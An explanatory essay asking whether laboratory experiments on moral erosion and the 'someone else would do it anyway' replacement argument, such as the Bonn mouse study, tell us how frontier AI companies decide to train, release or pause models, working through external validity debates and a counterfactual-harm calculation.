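# Do laboratory experiments on moral erosion tell us how frontier AI developers decide?

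## The experiments and the decisions they are applied to

Moral erosion occurs when a market, a group or some other competitive setting makes people less willing to forgo money to avoid harming others. Economists look for it in the laboratory by offering volunteers small sums for choices that harm others. In the best-known experiment, students in Bonn could accept ten euros in exchange for the death of a mouse.

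Chief executives of AI companies also stand to gain from something that may hurt others, on a scale no laboratory can copy. One reason they give for continuing development is that their rivals would continue without them. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote in November 2026 that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He argued that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. Does the student's choice about a mouse help us predict or judge the chief executive's choice about a training run?

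Both cases may involve the claim "if we don't, someone else will". The replacement argument is a neutral name for this claim, whether it is an excuse, a true prediction or a good reason. Someone makes a replacement excuse when they justify a harmful act by saying that another would do it anyway, and give this more weight than the true effect of abstaining warrants. Suppose a trader is 90% sure that a competitor would step in. Abstaining would still have a 10% chance of preventing the harm, and he is making an excuse if he treats that chance as zero. Economists' usage varies. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) applies "replacement excuse" to any use of the argument in defence of narrow self-interest, while others write of a "replacement logic". The paper also finds signs that a clear social norm can limit such use.

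The argument is common outside the laboratory. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, collect examples from corruption, doping and the arms trade. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then a British minister, told the House of Commons that if Britain suspended arms sales to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would supply the arms instead. He may have been right, but whether that justified the sales is a separate question. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for his part in hiding Enron's losses, said of his own role that "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

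### The mouse experiment

In *Morals and markets* (*Science*, 2013), Falk and Szech investigated whether trading changes how people value harm to a third party. They chose the death of a mouse as the harm because it was real and most people would think it wrong to cause for money.

The animals were "surplus" mice, which laboratories had bred for research and then found unsuitable. Such mice are commonly gassed, even when healthy. The experimenters bought every mouse that a subject saved and paid for its keep. They therefore had a true replacement argument, since all of these mice would have died without the experiment. Their subjects could hardly use this argument. In a later study with the same kind of mice, Falk, Neuber and Szech revealed only in a debriefing at the end that the mice would have been gassed by default. Beforehand, subjects saw a picture of a mouse and a video of the gassing,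 and read that a mouse, if saved, would live for about two years.

In the individual condition, 124 people decided alone. Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) quotes the instructions, which told each subject that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" and offered two trivia quizzes. Everyone received 20 euros for taking part. Subjects could pick Quiz A, and the mouse lived, or Quiz B, which paid another 10 euros, and the mouse died. Fifty-seven of the 124, or 46 per cent, chose Quiz B.

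The bilateral condition put 72 people into pairs. In each pair, a seller with a mouse in her care bargained with a buyer over 20 euros. If they agreed on a price, the seller kept the price, the buyer kept the rest, and the mouse died. If they did not agree, the mouse lived and neither earned anything from the trade. They bargained in a double auction, in which both sides post offers and either can accept the other's. Draxler (2013) reports in *Markets Make Us Less Moral* that 72 per cent of the sellers, or 26 of 36, were willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less.

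The traders played ten rounds, but only one, drawn at random, counted for payment. Falk and Szech classed each seller by the lowest price she was ready to accept in any round. A seller who held out for nine rounds and gave way in one therefore counts among the 72 per cent, whereas people in the individual condition had only one chance to give way.

In the multilateral condition, seven buyers faced nine sellers in one market. 76 per cent of sellers accepted a mouse's death for 10 euros or less, and the average price fell to 5.10 euros, as The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013) reported.

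In one of Falk and Szech's controls, individuals marked the point on a list of rising prices at which they would take the money, and the results matched those of the simple choice. In another, a coupon was at stake instead of a mouse. Sellers gave up the coupon about as often as individuals did, which suggests that the gap between sellers and individuals involves morals and is not just an effect of bargaining.

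The two economists named three mechanisms for this effect of trading when they replied to *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*, a letter in which Luetge and Rusch (2013) objected that the moral effects of real markets depend mostly on the rules around them. Traders see others buying and selling and draw conclusions about what is normal. They share the guilt, because a trade takes two people. And in a market with many traders, each may doubt that he is pivotal, meaning that a different choice by him would change the outcome. Only the third mechanism is the replacement argument. Falk put it in everyday words in the University of Bonn's press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013): "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will."

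The argument that someone else would do it anyway is false in the bilateral condition, where there was one seller and one buyer, and either could save the mouse by refusing. Yet the share of willing sellers was 26 percentage points higher there than in the individual condition, and adding other traders raised it by only four more. Most of the well-known gap between individuals and markets therefore appeared when nobody else could have made the trade. The falling price is also weak evidence of moral erosion. *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2016) compared markets in which each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccine with markets in which trade hurt no one, and found nearly the same prices in both. Prices depended on the ratio of buyers to sellers, while moral reluctance affected the number of trades.

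The main dispute over the Bonn results is whether one person's choice at a fixed price measures the same thing as a price reached through repeated bargaining. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that it does not, because shoppers in ordinary markets take or leave a fixed price. They add that almost the same share of mice died in the individual condition (45.9 per cent) as in the bilateral one (47.7 per cent).

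### What the experiments have in common

Later experimenters kept the basic trade of money against harm but changed the setting. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, replaced the mouse with a leprosy patient in India. Students in Zurich could take part of 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the experimenters withheld a 60-franc donation that would have paid for an operation. The experiment tested students with and without a market, for one round or ten, in all four combinations. Comparing one round without a market to ten rounds with one, as in Bonn, produced nearly the same gap as the Bonn experiment, with 41 per cent accepting 10 francs or less in the first case and 75 per cent in the second. When both groups had one round, the figures were 41 per cent without a market and 42 per cent with one. When both had ten, they were 69 and 75 per cent,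 a difference that could easily be due to chance. Repetition had produced the gap, and many subjects seem to have kept to their standard in some rounds and dropped it in others.

That result does not refute the replacement argument, because these markets were also pairs in which each trader could stop the deal. In *Morals in multi-unit markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) had five buyers and five sellers trade, and every trade cancelled a donation of about 1.50 euros for measles vaccine. In one version, each person could trade a single unit per period. In another, any one trader could serve the entire market, so the replacement argument was true, since abstaining changed nothing as long as somebody else was willing to trade. The share of people who tried to make trades that did comparatively large harm and earned them almost nothing was 16 per cent in the first version and 83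 per cent in the second. This is much better evidence than the mouse market that people act on the replacement argument, and the individual choices used as the baseline were repeated as many times as the markets. Ziegler and colleagues also found some erosion in the single-unit market, whereas Bartling and colleagues found none in their pairs, so it remains unclear whether markets in themselves erode morals. Other experiments of this kind involve no trade. Falk and colleagues, for example, had groups of eight people simultaneously decide the fate of eight mice.

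For all their variety, these studies resemble one another in ways that matter once somebody carries their results to a company.

- The payments are small. A subject gains something like 10 or 20 euros, on top of a fee for turning up.
- Subjects are anonymous. They sit at computer terminals, and no one outside the laboratory learns who chose what.
- The victim is known, at least as a type: a mouse in a picture, a patient who needs one particular operation, a child without a vaccine.
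- The harm is close to certain. Where there are several rounds, chance decides which of them counts, but in that round the harm follows from the deal and nobody has to guess at it.
- The choice is a one-off. Ten rounds still fit into a single session of an hour or two, and subjects then go home without a reputation to keep up or a strategy to revise.
- Nobody has an employer. The subjects are mostly students, they act on their own account, and they answer to no board, colleague or shareholder.

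Experimenters choose most of these features because a simple setting lets them change one thing and see its effect. An AI company's decisions have almost none of these features.

### What a frontier developer decides

A frontier developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its leaders make several decisions about each model, rather than a single choice between money and harm. They decide whether to start training it, whether to use it inside the company, and whether to release it to customers. At each point, they also decide whether to pause, which means to delay or stop for safety reasons.

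A developer can make these decisions separately. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model (the initial stage of training) from November to January at the earliest, delayed the full internal use of another model and paused the general release of new frontier models. Developers use their models in research on the next ones, so a company could keep a model from the public and still speed up its own progress with it. Anthropic therefore announced that it would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help to build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. In the mouse experiment the animal either lives or dies, whereas a developer can choose how long to wait and can hold back one use of a model while permitting another.

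Many more people influence a developer's decision than influenced the outcome in any of the experiments. The chief executive announces and defends the decision, at OpenAI together with the company's president. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on limits to AI on the same day as Amodei's. Below the executives, researchers build the models and security staff look for weaknesses. Outsiders also have some influence. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, review internal data and interview employees. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November 2026, when its stock market flotation raised 81 billion dollars, the largest on record.

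Few of these people joined the field by chance. Amodei worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before he left to help found a competitor, and in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) he counts himself among those most convinced that AI capabilities will improve very fast. A company founded on a belief about AI attracts people who hold it, whereas students recruited for an experiment have a mixture of opinions about mice.

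The replacement argument depends partly on how close the rivals are. In the essay that WSOC-TV covered, Amodei estimates that American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He has a stake in that estimate, because close rivals make a six-week delay look like a larger sacrifice, and he used it to make that point. If it is roughly right, a developer that stopped alone would probably delay a given capability by months rather than prevent it. But this depends on whether rivals speed up, keep their pace or slow down too. They can also watch one another and change their minds over time, while traders in a laboratory have only minutes to do so.

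The possible harm is also different in kind. Some researchers, including some at Anthropic, have warned that self-improving AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. A student who takes the ten euros knows what happens to the mouse, whereas the leaders of an AI company disagree about what a training run will lead to and will still disagree after they have started it.

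The two settings differ in five main ways, any of which might make the replacement argument more or less influential in a company than in a laboratory.

| Difference | Laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and diffuse victims | One mouse, or one withheld donation for an operation or a vaccine; the harm follows once the choice counts | Possibly very many people, whom nobody can name in advance; experts disagree on whether the harm will come and how likely it is |
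| Organisational roles | Subjects act for themselves, alone, in pairs or in small groups of strangers | Executives, researchers, security staff, investors and outside assessors each influence part of the decision, and many have duties to an employer |
| Public scrutiny | Subjects are anonymous and explain themselves to nobody | Named leaders announce their decisions and defend them before the press, politicians, staff and shareholders |
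| Very large stakes | About 10 to 20 euros against one mouse or one donation | Many billions of dollars and a place at the front of an industry, against harms that some researchers think could include human extinction, and with large possible benefits |
| Self-selection | Mostly students who sign up for a paid session and whom the experimenters place in a condition | Founders and employees who chose this industry, often with strong beliefs about AI before they joined |

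## What it means for a laboratory result to transfer

All five differences bear on external validity, the degree to which a finding from one study holds for other people, treatments, outcomes or settings. A study has internal validity when its comparison correctly identifies cause and effect among the people who took part. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) argue in *External Validity* that social scientists have worked hard on internal validity and neglected external validity. They reviewed more than 1,000 articles from 12 journals and found that about 65 per cent mentioned external validity in some way, but very few had a dedicated discussion of it.

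Validity is a property of an inference, not of an experiment, so the mouse experiment could support a claim about students in Cologne but not one about chief executives. Findley and colleagues call it generalisability when researchers extend a result to the population they sampled, and transportability when they extend it to a different one. Applying the Bonn result to the leaders of OpenAI or Anthropic means transporting it, which is usually harder because the sample includes nobody from that group.

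### People, treatments, outcomes and settings

The participants in the mouse experiment were mostly students, while the people who decide for AI developers are executives. This difference alone does not invalidate the inference. Even if executives are more callous than students both alone and in a market, trading might change their choices by about as much. The inference is weaker if the traits that bring someone to the top of an AI company also change how that person responds to competition.

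A treatment is whatever the experimenter varies. In Bonn it was whether participants decided alone or bargained over a mouse. Among AI developers it would be rivalry between a few firms that build similar products and watch one another for months, without haggling with a partner over the price of a harm. The Bonn treatment also combined trading with repetition, and Bartling and colleagues traced a similar gap between individual and market decisions to the repetition. Anyone who applies the result to a company has to decide which of the two to apply. If repetition caused the gap, the relevant fact about a developer may be that it faces a similar decision with every new model, which it would do even without rivals.

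Outcomes differ just as much. Falk and Szech recorded whether a person would accept a mouse's death for ten euros or less. The relevant outcomes in a company are whether leaders start a training run before the safeguards are ready, or release a model on schedule despite a warning. The laboratory choice stands in for these decisions, and its value depends on whether competition affects both in the same way.

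A setting is the surroundings in which people choose, such as a computer room at a German university or a firm with lawyers, shareholders and press attention. Everyone in a single experiment shares nearly the same setting, so no analysis of the Bonn data can show how people would have chosen in a different one.

Findley and colleagues add time and mechanisms to these four parts, and they warn that the parts interact. They imagine a survey experiment in Liberia on whether aid increases social trust. Its result might hold in a later year, or with another measure of trust, but fail when both change. The same could happen here. Suppose one team repeated the mouse experiment with chief executives, and another had students play the managers of an imaginary AI company. If both teams found moral erosion, we would still not know how chief executives decide about AI models.

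The review also puts the problem as a sum:

δ̂(S) = δ(P) + b(S1) + b(S2) + b(P) + b(V)

The term on the left is the effect that researchers measure in their sample, and δ(P) is the effect in the population they care about. The other terms are errors. The error b(S1) arises when the people in the two conditions differed from the start, and b(S2) when the two groups would have responded differently to the treatment. Random assignment removes both on average, but it does not reduce b(P), which arises when people outside the sample respond differently from those in it, or b(V), which arises when the treatment and outcome are not the ones of interest. Recruiting another thousand students in Bonn would not reduce b(P) or b(V) either.

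### Mechanism, sign and size

How much these errors matter depends on what one claims. A modest claim is that the mechanism exists outside the laboratory, meaning that some people cause harm more readily because they believe others would cause it anyway. A stronger claim is that the effect has the same sign among AI developers, so that competition makes their leaders more willing to accept harm. The strongest claim is that the effect has the same size, which would require a shift among executives comparable to the 26-percentage-point difference between sellers in pairs and individuals in Bonn.

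Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most experiments can fairly be expected to predict only the direction of an effect outside the laboratory. Experimenters usually want to learn the direction, and many of their statistical tests use nothing else. Because they leave out everything they consider secondary, they have no reason to expect an effect of the same size where those things are present. For example, economists who tested designs for the American radio spectrum auctions in the laboratory hoped to find principles that would hold in the real auctions, but did not expect the revenue differences to match.

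Kessler and Vesterlund state the argument mathematically, building on a framework that Falk, of the mouse experiment, published with James Heckman in 2009. The outcome is Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N), where the X's are all the causes of Y. Here, Y is a leader's willingness to accept a harm, and X₁ is the number of rivals who might cause it instead. The remaining X's include the stakes, the publicity and the leader's character. For the size of an effect to carry over, f must be separable in X₁ and Y must be linear in X₁. This means one more rival must add the same amount to Y whether the company already has one rival or ten, and whatever the other causes are. For the sign to carry over, Y only has to move in the same direction whenever X₁ rises, whatever the other causes are.

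This requirement is much weaker, but it may still not be met. If customers prefer the developer with the best safety record and can choose among several, an additional rival might make a company more careful. Traders in the Bonn experiment had no such incentive, because sparing a mouse could not win them business.

Kessler and Vesterlund describe two cases in which an effect changed direction between the laboratory and the field. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays what he bid, whether he wins or not. Theory and laboratory experiments had both suggested that charities would raise more money this way than with other methods, but in two field studies they raised less, because many potential donors stayed away, whereas the laboratory subjects had all taken part. Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, brought in less than sealed bids in the laboratory but more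 in a field study. The price had fallen by about 1 or 2 per cent of its maximum every second in the laboratory, and by about 5 per cent a day in the field. Katok and Kwasnica later produced both results in a laboratory by changing how fast the price fell.

Kessler and Vesterlund nevertheless know of no evidence that scrutiny, student subjects or the other differences at issue in the debate about laboratories have reversed an effect. They attribute both reversals to features of the decision that the experiments left out but could have included. This seems right as a defence of laboratories, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to apply an existing experiment, which still lacks those features. Both features have counterparts in the AI industry, where people who think the work too dangerous can stay out of it and those inside have months to reconsider.

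Experimenters can test a claim about the sign of an effect by deliberately varying the people, harms and rules. If the sign is the same in every version, and the case of interest lies between those versions, the sign should hold there too. Experiments with mice, leprosy operations and measles vaccines are a start. But a frontier developer's stakes and publicity lie far outside the range these experiments cover, so applying their results to a developer is still an extrapolation.

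### Levitt and List against Camerer

The best-known case against extrapolation of this kind comes from two economists at Chicago. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, start from a simple model of a person *i* who chooses an action *a*:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

U is the person's overall satisfaction, W the part that comes from wealth and M the moral part, which is negative when the action seems wrong. The letter v stands for the stakes, n for the strength of the social norm against the action, and s for the scrutiny the person is under. Stronger norms and closer scrutiny lower M. Higher stakes raise the monetary gain but also lower M, because they increase the harm to others. Levitt and List expect money to matter more relative to morality as stakes rise, though they allow for exceptions and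 find only partial support in the experiments.

They object that laboratories set these quantities at unusual levels. Subjects know that a researcher is recording what they do, even if they are anonymous to the outside world. They have also volunteered, and may want to please. List had tested the laboratory's effect on sports-card dealers. When dealers sold cards in an experiment, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to the same kind of dealers at a card show, who did not know they were being studied. The link between price and quality nearly vanished, except where buyers could have the card graded and might come back.

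Behavior also depends on context, and experimenters control only part of it. In one study cited by Levitt and List, how often people betrayed a partner in a prisoner's dilemma depended heavily on whether the game was called "Community" or "Wall Street". The available options also affect what people choose. People who can give away part of ten dollars often do, but they give little once the rules also let them take money from the other player. A student deciding alone in Bonn could only save the mouse or take ten euros and let it die, while a developer can also lobby for a law that binds its rivals.

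The evidence on selection is harder to interpret. Fehr and List had chief executives and students in Costa Rica play a game in which one player entrusts money to another, and the executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than the students. The executives may behave the same way in daily life. Levitt and List also suggest that executives may be more sensitive to being watched, or that the sums were so small to them that behaving well cost them nothing. Only the first explanation would give us reason to expect the same behavior when billions are at stake.

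In a 2010 reply, as Kessler and Vesterlund summarise it, the experimental economist Colin Camerer argued that these features of the laboratory change behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can alter nearly all of them to imitate a particular setting. He saw no evidence that experiments built to imitate a setting had failed to predict behaviour there. He also distinguished a policy view of experiments, which aims to forecast what will happen in a given place, from a science view, which looks for general principles. He held that on the science view it does not matter whether a result carries over to any particular place.

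Kessler and Vesterlund do not accept this last step, because a general principle that holds only in the laboratory would not be general. In any case, the step cannot help with AI companies. How particular leaders will decide is a question for the policy view, on which Camerer himself considers external validity crucial, and the mouse experiment does not imitate a company. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answered Camerer that economists need to run more field experiments connecting the laboratory to the field before they can draw strong conclusions about the step from one to the other.

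Much of Levitt and List's case holds up after this exchange. Moral behaviour does vary with scrutiny, context, stakes and selection, and nobody should expect a percentage measured in a laboratory to be the same in a boardroom. But the further conclusion that laboratory experiments mislead us about the direction of moral effects does not hold up, and Levitt and List hardly defend it. In a companion article that year, they wrote that qualitative findings probably generalise even where magnitudes do not.

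Their criticism also applies mainly to measurements of levels, such as how generous or trustworthy people are. Moral erosion is measured as a difference between two conditions, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. Suppose the experimenter's presence kept 10 per cent of subjects in each condition of the mouse experiment from letting the animal die. If the experimenter had been absent, 56 and 82 per cent would have let it die instead of 46 and 72, and the gap would still be 26 points. The gap would change if observation affected the two conditions unequally, for instance because a person deciding alone feels watched while a trader feels that he shares the blame.

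Levitt and List expect laboratory experiments to make anonymous traders in financial markets look more decent than they are, but they think experiments may understate the decency of people whose choices are seen on television or by their children. The heads of AI companies face both very high stakes and intense publicity. In Levitt and List's model, these can push behavior in opposite directions, and the model includes no numbers for judging which effect is stronger.

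Predicting what one particular person will do is harder still. Benz and Meier compared what people gave to charities in an experiment with what the same people gave outside it, and found some correlation. Yet people who had never given to the charities before the experiment gave 60 per cent of their experimental money, and those who gave nothing in the two years after it had given more than half. If a chief executive chose to spare the mouse in the Bonn experiment, we would learn rather little about what he would decide about his next training run.

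### Forty-five tests of one hypothesis

Many different experiments could test a hypothesis such as "competition makes people behave less morally", but the debate so far treats an experiment as a fixed thing that may or may not carry over to the world. A researcher has to choose the harm, the form of competition and the payment, and another competent researcher would choose differently. To measure how much these choices matter, Huber and colleagues (PNAS, 2023) had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition affects moral behaviour. The pooled results showed a small harmful effect, but the effect varied between designs by more than its average size.

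Some variation is due to chance, because each design has its own sample of people. The variation that matters here is the part that would remain if every team had unlimited subjects. Suppose the true effects of different designs follow a bell curve whose standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, equals the average effect. About 16 per cent of designs would then have a true effect in the opposite direction, with competition making people behave better. If the standard deviation were twice the average, about 31 per cent would.

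Even a large experiment can therefore measure an effect precisely under its own design and still be a poor guide to what another design would find. The reported margin of error covers chance variation in the sample, but not variation between designs. This weakens Kessler and Vesterlund's defence of the sign but does not overturn it, since betting on the usual direction would still succeed more often than not in both of these invented cases. The odds are probably worse for an AI company, because it differs from all forty-five designs in ways that they hardly differ from one another. The project also tested competition in general, so its average does not show how much of the effect, if any, comes from the thought that someone else would do the harm.

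### Lenient emissions tests

Studying real firms might avoid these problems, but it has difficulties too. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) recalls that economists long had little choice but to study them, and that "data the world happens to provide" make it difficult to identify causes. A 2013 study by Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel illustrates both the appeal and the difficulty of this approach. They found that businesses that test vehicle emissions become more lenient when they face more competition.

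This is valuable evidence on the sign of the effect, because competition and misconduct went together in a real trade. The inspectors were doing their ordinary work, with no experimenter present, for customers who could take their business elsewhere. The harm is also more like that of AI than the death of a mouse is, because a dirty car that passes inspection pollutes the air of people the inspector will never meet.

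But the study does not isolate the replacement excuse. A motorist whose car fails at one station may take it, and his future business, to another, so a strict inspector loses more customers where there are many stations. A greedy inspector therefore has reason enough to be lenient, even if he never tells himself that the car would have passed at another station anyway. Another inspector may tell himself exactly that and care little about the lost fee. The inspection records look the same in both cases.

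More data of the same kind would not separate the two motives, because the same nearby competitor creates both. The inspector may lose the motorist's business if he is strict, and he can excuse passing the car because the competitor would probably pass it anyway. A laboratory experiment can separate the motives by holding a subject's payment constant and changing only whether somebody else could cause the harm. AI developers are in the inspector's position. A rival that would release a similar model threatens their revenue and makes the replacement argument more plausible, so a company that speeds up when a competitor gets close may be acting on either motive or both.

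## Excuse, true prediction or good reason

An inspector who passes a dirty car may tell himself that the station down the road would have passed it anyway. He may say this to ease his guilt about taking the motorist's money, without ever having asked whether it is true. He may know the other station well and correctly predict that failing the car would not keep it off the road. Or he may believe that the other station would do worse, for instance by hiding the fault from the owner, so that the car will pollute less if he passes it himself.

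Only the excuse counts as moral erosion. An inspector who correctly predicts that refusing changes nothing may care about clean air as much as he ever did. An inspector who passes the car to keep it away from a worse station is acting for the people who breathe the fumes, provided he has judged the other station honestly. Both pass the car and give the same explanation as an inspector who is making an excuse. To tell the three apart, we need to know how much harm a refusal would have prevented and how much the inspector believed it would prevent.

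### Counterfactual harm

Suppose an actor causes harm h by acting. If he abstains, a rival acts instead with probability r and causes harm k. The counterfactual harm of acting is the harm that follows from it minus the harm that would have followed from abstaining:

h − r·k

Three invented cases show how much depends on r and k.

| Illustration | h | r | k | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
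| A: equally harmful rival, very likely to step in | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| B: worse rival, very likely to step in | 10 | 0.9 | 12 | 10 − 10.8 = −0.8 |
| C: worse rival, as likely as not to step in | 10 | 0.5 | 12 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

The actor in case A does ten units of harm but leaves the world only one unit worse off. In case B, where the rival would do more harm than the actor, the world is slightly better off if he acts. Case C has the same rival, but acting does a good deal of net harm because half the time nobody would have stepped in. Even when the rival is worse, acting reduces harm only if the replacement probability r is greater than h/k, which is 83 per cent with these numbers.

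Boris Johnson defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that the countries taking Britain's place would have fewer scruples, which is the kind of argument in case B. Falk and colleagues call this a refined version of the replacement argument and suspect that it is often a mere excuse. The formula can measure the size of such an excuse. If someone argues as though case B applies when the facts are those of case C, the argument leaves out 4.8 units of harm.

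The formula includes only the consequences of an act. Consequentialists judge acts this way, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. For a deontologist, r may not matter at all. Andrew Fastow took this view of his own part in the Enron fraud when he compared the replacement argument to excusing a murder because someone else would have committed it.

### Delay, reaction and belief

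Even a consequentialist needs to consider more than h, r and k, such as how long abstaining would delay the harm. Suppose a rival is certain to act and would be exactly as harmful, but needs six more months. The counterfactual harm calculated from h, r and k is then zero. But if the action causes ten units of harm a year, abstaining prevents five units. Others may also use those months to prepare, which would lower k.

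The formula also assumes that the rival stays out if the first actor goes ahead. This is true of a mouse, which can die only once, and of a single arms contract. It is false where both can act. Let s be the probability that the rival acts even though the first actor has acted too. If the two harms add up, the counterfactual harm becomes

h − (r − s)·k

With h and k both at 10 and r and s both at 0.9, the result is 10 instead of 1, because the rival's harm adds to the actor's own rather than replacing it. If acting spurs the rival on, s can exceed r, and abstaining then prevents more harm than the actor would cause directly. A developer that releases a model does not usually keep its rivals from releasing theirs, so the replacement argument is weaker for harms that accumulate with every model, such as criminal misuse, than for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

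Finally, r depends on what the rivals believe about one another. Suppose each of three companies would stop if it expected the other two to stop. If each expects the others to continue, all three continue, and their predictions are correct. Each company's r is then close to one, but only because the others reason the same way.

### Eight people and eight mice

Falk and colleagues tested how people respond when their own choice is unlikely to decide the outcome. They put 128 people into groups of eight and entrusted eight mice to each group. Everyone chose privately and at the same time between ten euros and nothing. If at least one member took the money, all eight mice died. In the comparison group, each person had decided alone about one mouse. This group is probably the one from the original mouse experiment, since the numbers match.

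In the groups, 58.6 per cent took the money, 12.6 percentage points more than among people deciding alone. A gap this wide would appear by chance about four times in a hundred if groups made no difference. All the mice died in all sixteen groups.

People in a group who took the money because they thought it made almost no difference were right about that. Suppose each of the seven others kills with probability 0.4. All seven spare the mice with probability 0.6⁷, or 0.028, so r, the probability that the mice die anyway, is about 97 per cent. Since h and k are both eight mice, taking the money kills an extra 0.22 of a mouse on average, compared with one mouse for a person who decides alone. At the rate at which people actually killed, the mice would have died anyway more than 99 times in 100.

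Subjects typically overestimated their chance of being pivotal. After choosing, they stated the probability that all seven others had spared the mice. The median answer was about 10 per cent, but the true figure, calculated from people's choices, was about 0.2 per cent. They therefore put r too low, whereas someone looking for an excuse would have put it too high. Those who thought themselves less likely to be pivotal took the money more often, with a correlation of −0.54.

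The 12.6-point difference may understate the effect of deciding in a group, because the groups had eight mice at stake and the individuals only one. Falk and colleagues fitted a model in which a consequentialist takes the ten euros if they matter at least as much to him as killing the mice does, after multiplying the latter by the chance he sees of his choice being pivotal. From this they estimate that only 8.9 per cent would have killed eight mice if they had decided alone, which would mean that the group setting added about 50 points. But nobody in the experiment decided alone about eight mice. The estimate also assumes that people's scruples are unrelated to what they expect of others, which is doubtful, since a person who cares little about mice may well assume that others care little too.

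A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity in Bonn that supports children with cancer. People deciding alone could take ten euros or have 15 euros go to the charity. In groups of eight, the charity received 120 euros only if all eight gave up their ten euros. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups, and no group made a donation. People in the groups then learned the outcome and unexpectedly had to choose again. The share taking the money rose by 12.5 points in the groups, but by less than one point among people who chose again alone. Repetition alone, which had produced the gap in the leprosy experiment, therefore had little effect here, and people changed their minds mainly after learning something about the others.

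In a further version 240 people, again in groups of eight, chose one after another and could see what those before them had done. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people who came later took the money. Taking it no longer made any difference to the donation, so this is the clearest case of a true prediction, though eight people still refused. The first person in each group could not be sure that the donation would be lost anyway, and in the first round only 43.3 per cent of them took the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone. The other 17 first movers refused, but the donation survived in only two of their groups. In the second round 76.7 per cent of first movers took the money. Some may have hoped to set an example and given up when nobody followed it.

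Falk and colleagues also used their estimates from the mouse experiment to calculate where behaviour would settle if people had correct beliefs. In groups of eight there is one stable outcome, in which practically every consequentialist kills. In groups of three, beliefs and behaviour would match at three points, with 14.0, 65.6 or 85.5 per cent killing. The probability that at least one of the two others would kill the mice anyway is 26 per cent at the lowest point and 98 per cent at the highest, although the people and their scruples are the same. These are calculations from one sample of students, but they matter for an industry with only a few companies at the frontier, where a high r may reflect what the companies expect of each other more than what they want.

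### Replacement, or the least scrupulous trader

Markets could produce the same pattern without anybody reasoning about replacement. If each trader can trade without limit, one unscrupulous buyer and one unscrupulous seller can do all the harm, however the others behave. The total harm then reflects the least moral traders and is little evidence about the rest. In the vaccine markets of Ziegler and colleagues, both this effect and reasoning about replacement were at work once any trader could serve the whole market, and much of the experiment was devoted to separating them.

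They first compared three markets instead of two. When each trader could make one trade per period, trading volume was 75.5 per cent of what purely selfish traders would have reached. When each could make three, in a market three times as large, the figure was 78.3 per cent. When any trader could make all fifteen trades, it was 99 per cent. So being able to trade more often made little difference as long as each trader could still prevent some trades by refusing.

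Next the experimenters looked at the least profitable trades, in which a buyer and a seller shared 20 cents and cancelled a donation of 1.50 euros. In the unrestricted market, 94 per cent of the less scrupulous half of traders and 72 per cent of the more scrupulous half tried to make such trades. They then formed markets entirely of people whose concern for the donations was close to the median, and told those people so. Even without the least scrupulous traders, these markets completed 99.8 per cent of possible trades, against 100 per cent in markets that mixed the most and the least scrupulous.

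To test the effect of beliefs directly, Ziegler and colleagues showed traders real results from an earlier session, in which either many people or nobody had still been trading at that point. Those who saw no trading expected 3.7 fewer of the other nine to be active. On the side of the market that moved first, the share who tried to trade was also 26 percentage points lower. This is stronger evidence than the mouse experiment that expecting others to do harm makes people do it, because the experimenters changed the traders' beliefs. In the mouse experiment, beliefs and scruples might have been correlated from the start.

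It is less certain that people considered whether the outcome depended on them. A trader who learns that others carried on may simply follow the crowd, or conclude that trading is acceptable. When traders were asked directly for the probability that a trade depended on them, their answers were unrelated to how many others they expected to be active. However, their view of what was acceptable seems not to have changed. In every kind of market, participants on average rated cancelling a donation of 1.50 euros for one euro as somewhat inappropriate or worse.

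So most of the traders acted against a norm they shared. Only 9 per cent of the people in the unrestricted market would cancel a donation for 20 cents when deciding alone, but the great majority tried to when trading. Ziegler and colleagues call this a complete erosion of morals. By the counterfactual formula, the replacement argument need not be an excuse, since it was true in this market. The loss shows up only when we consider the traders together. The last three trades in a period cost the charity 4.50 euros and earned all the traders combined 60 cents.

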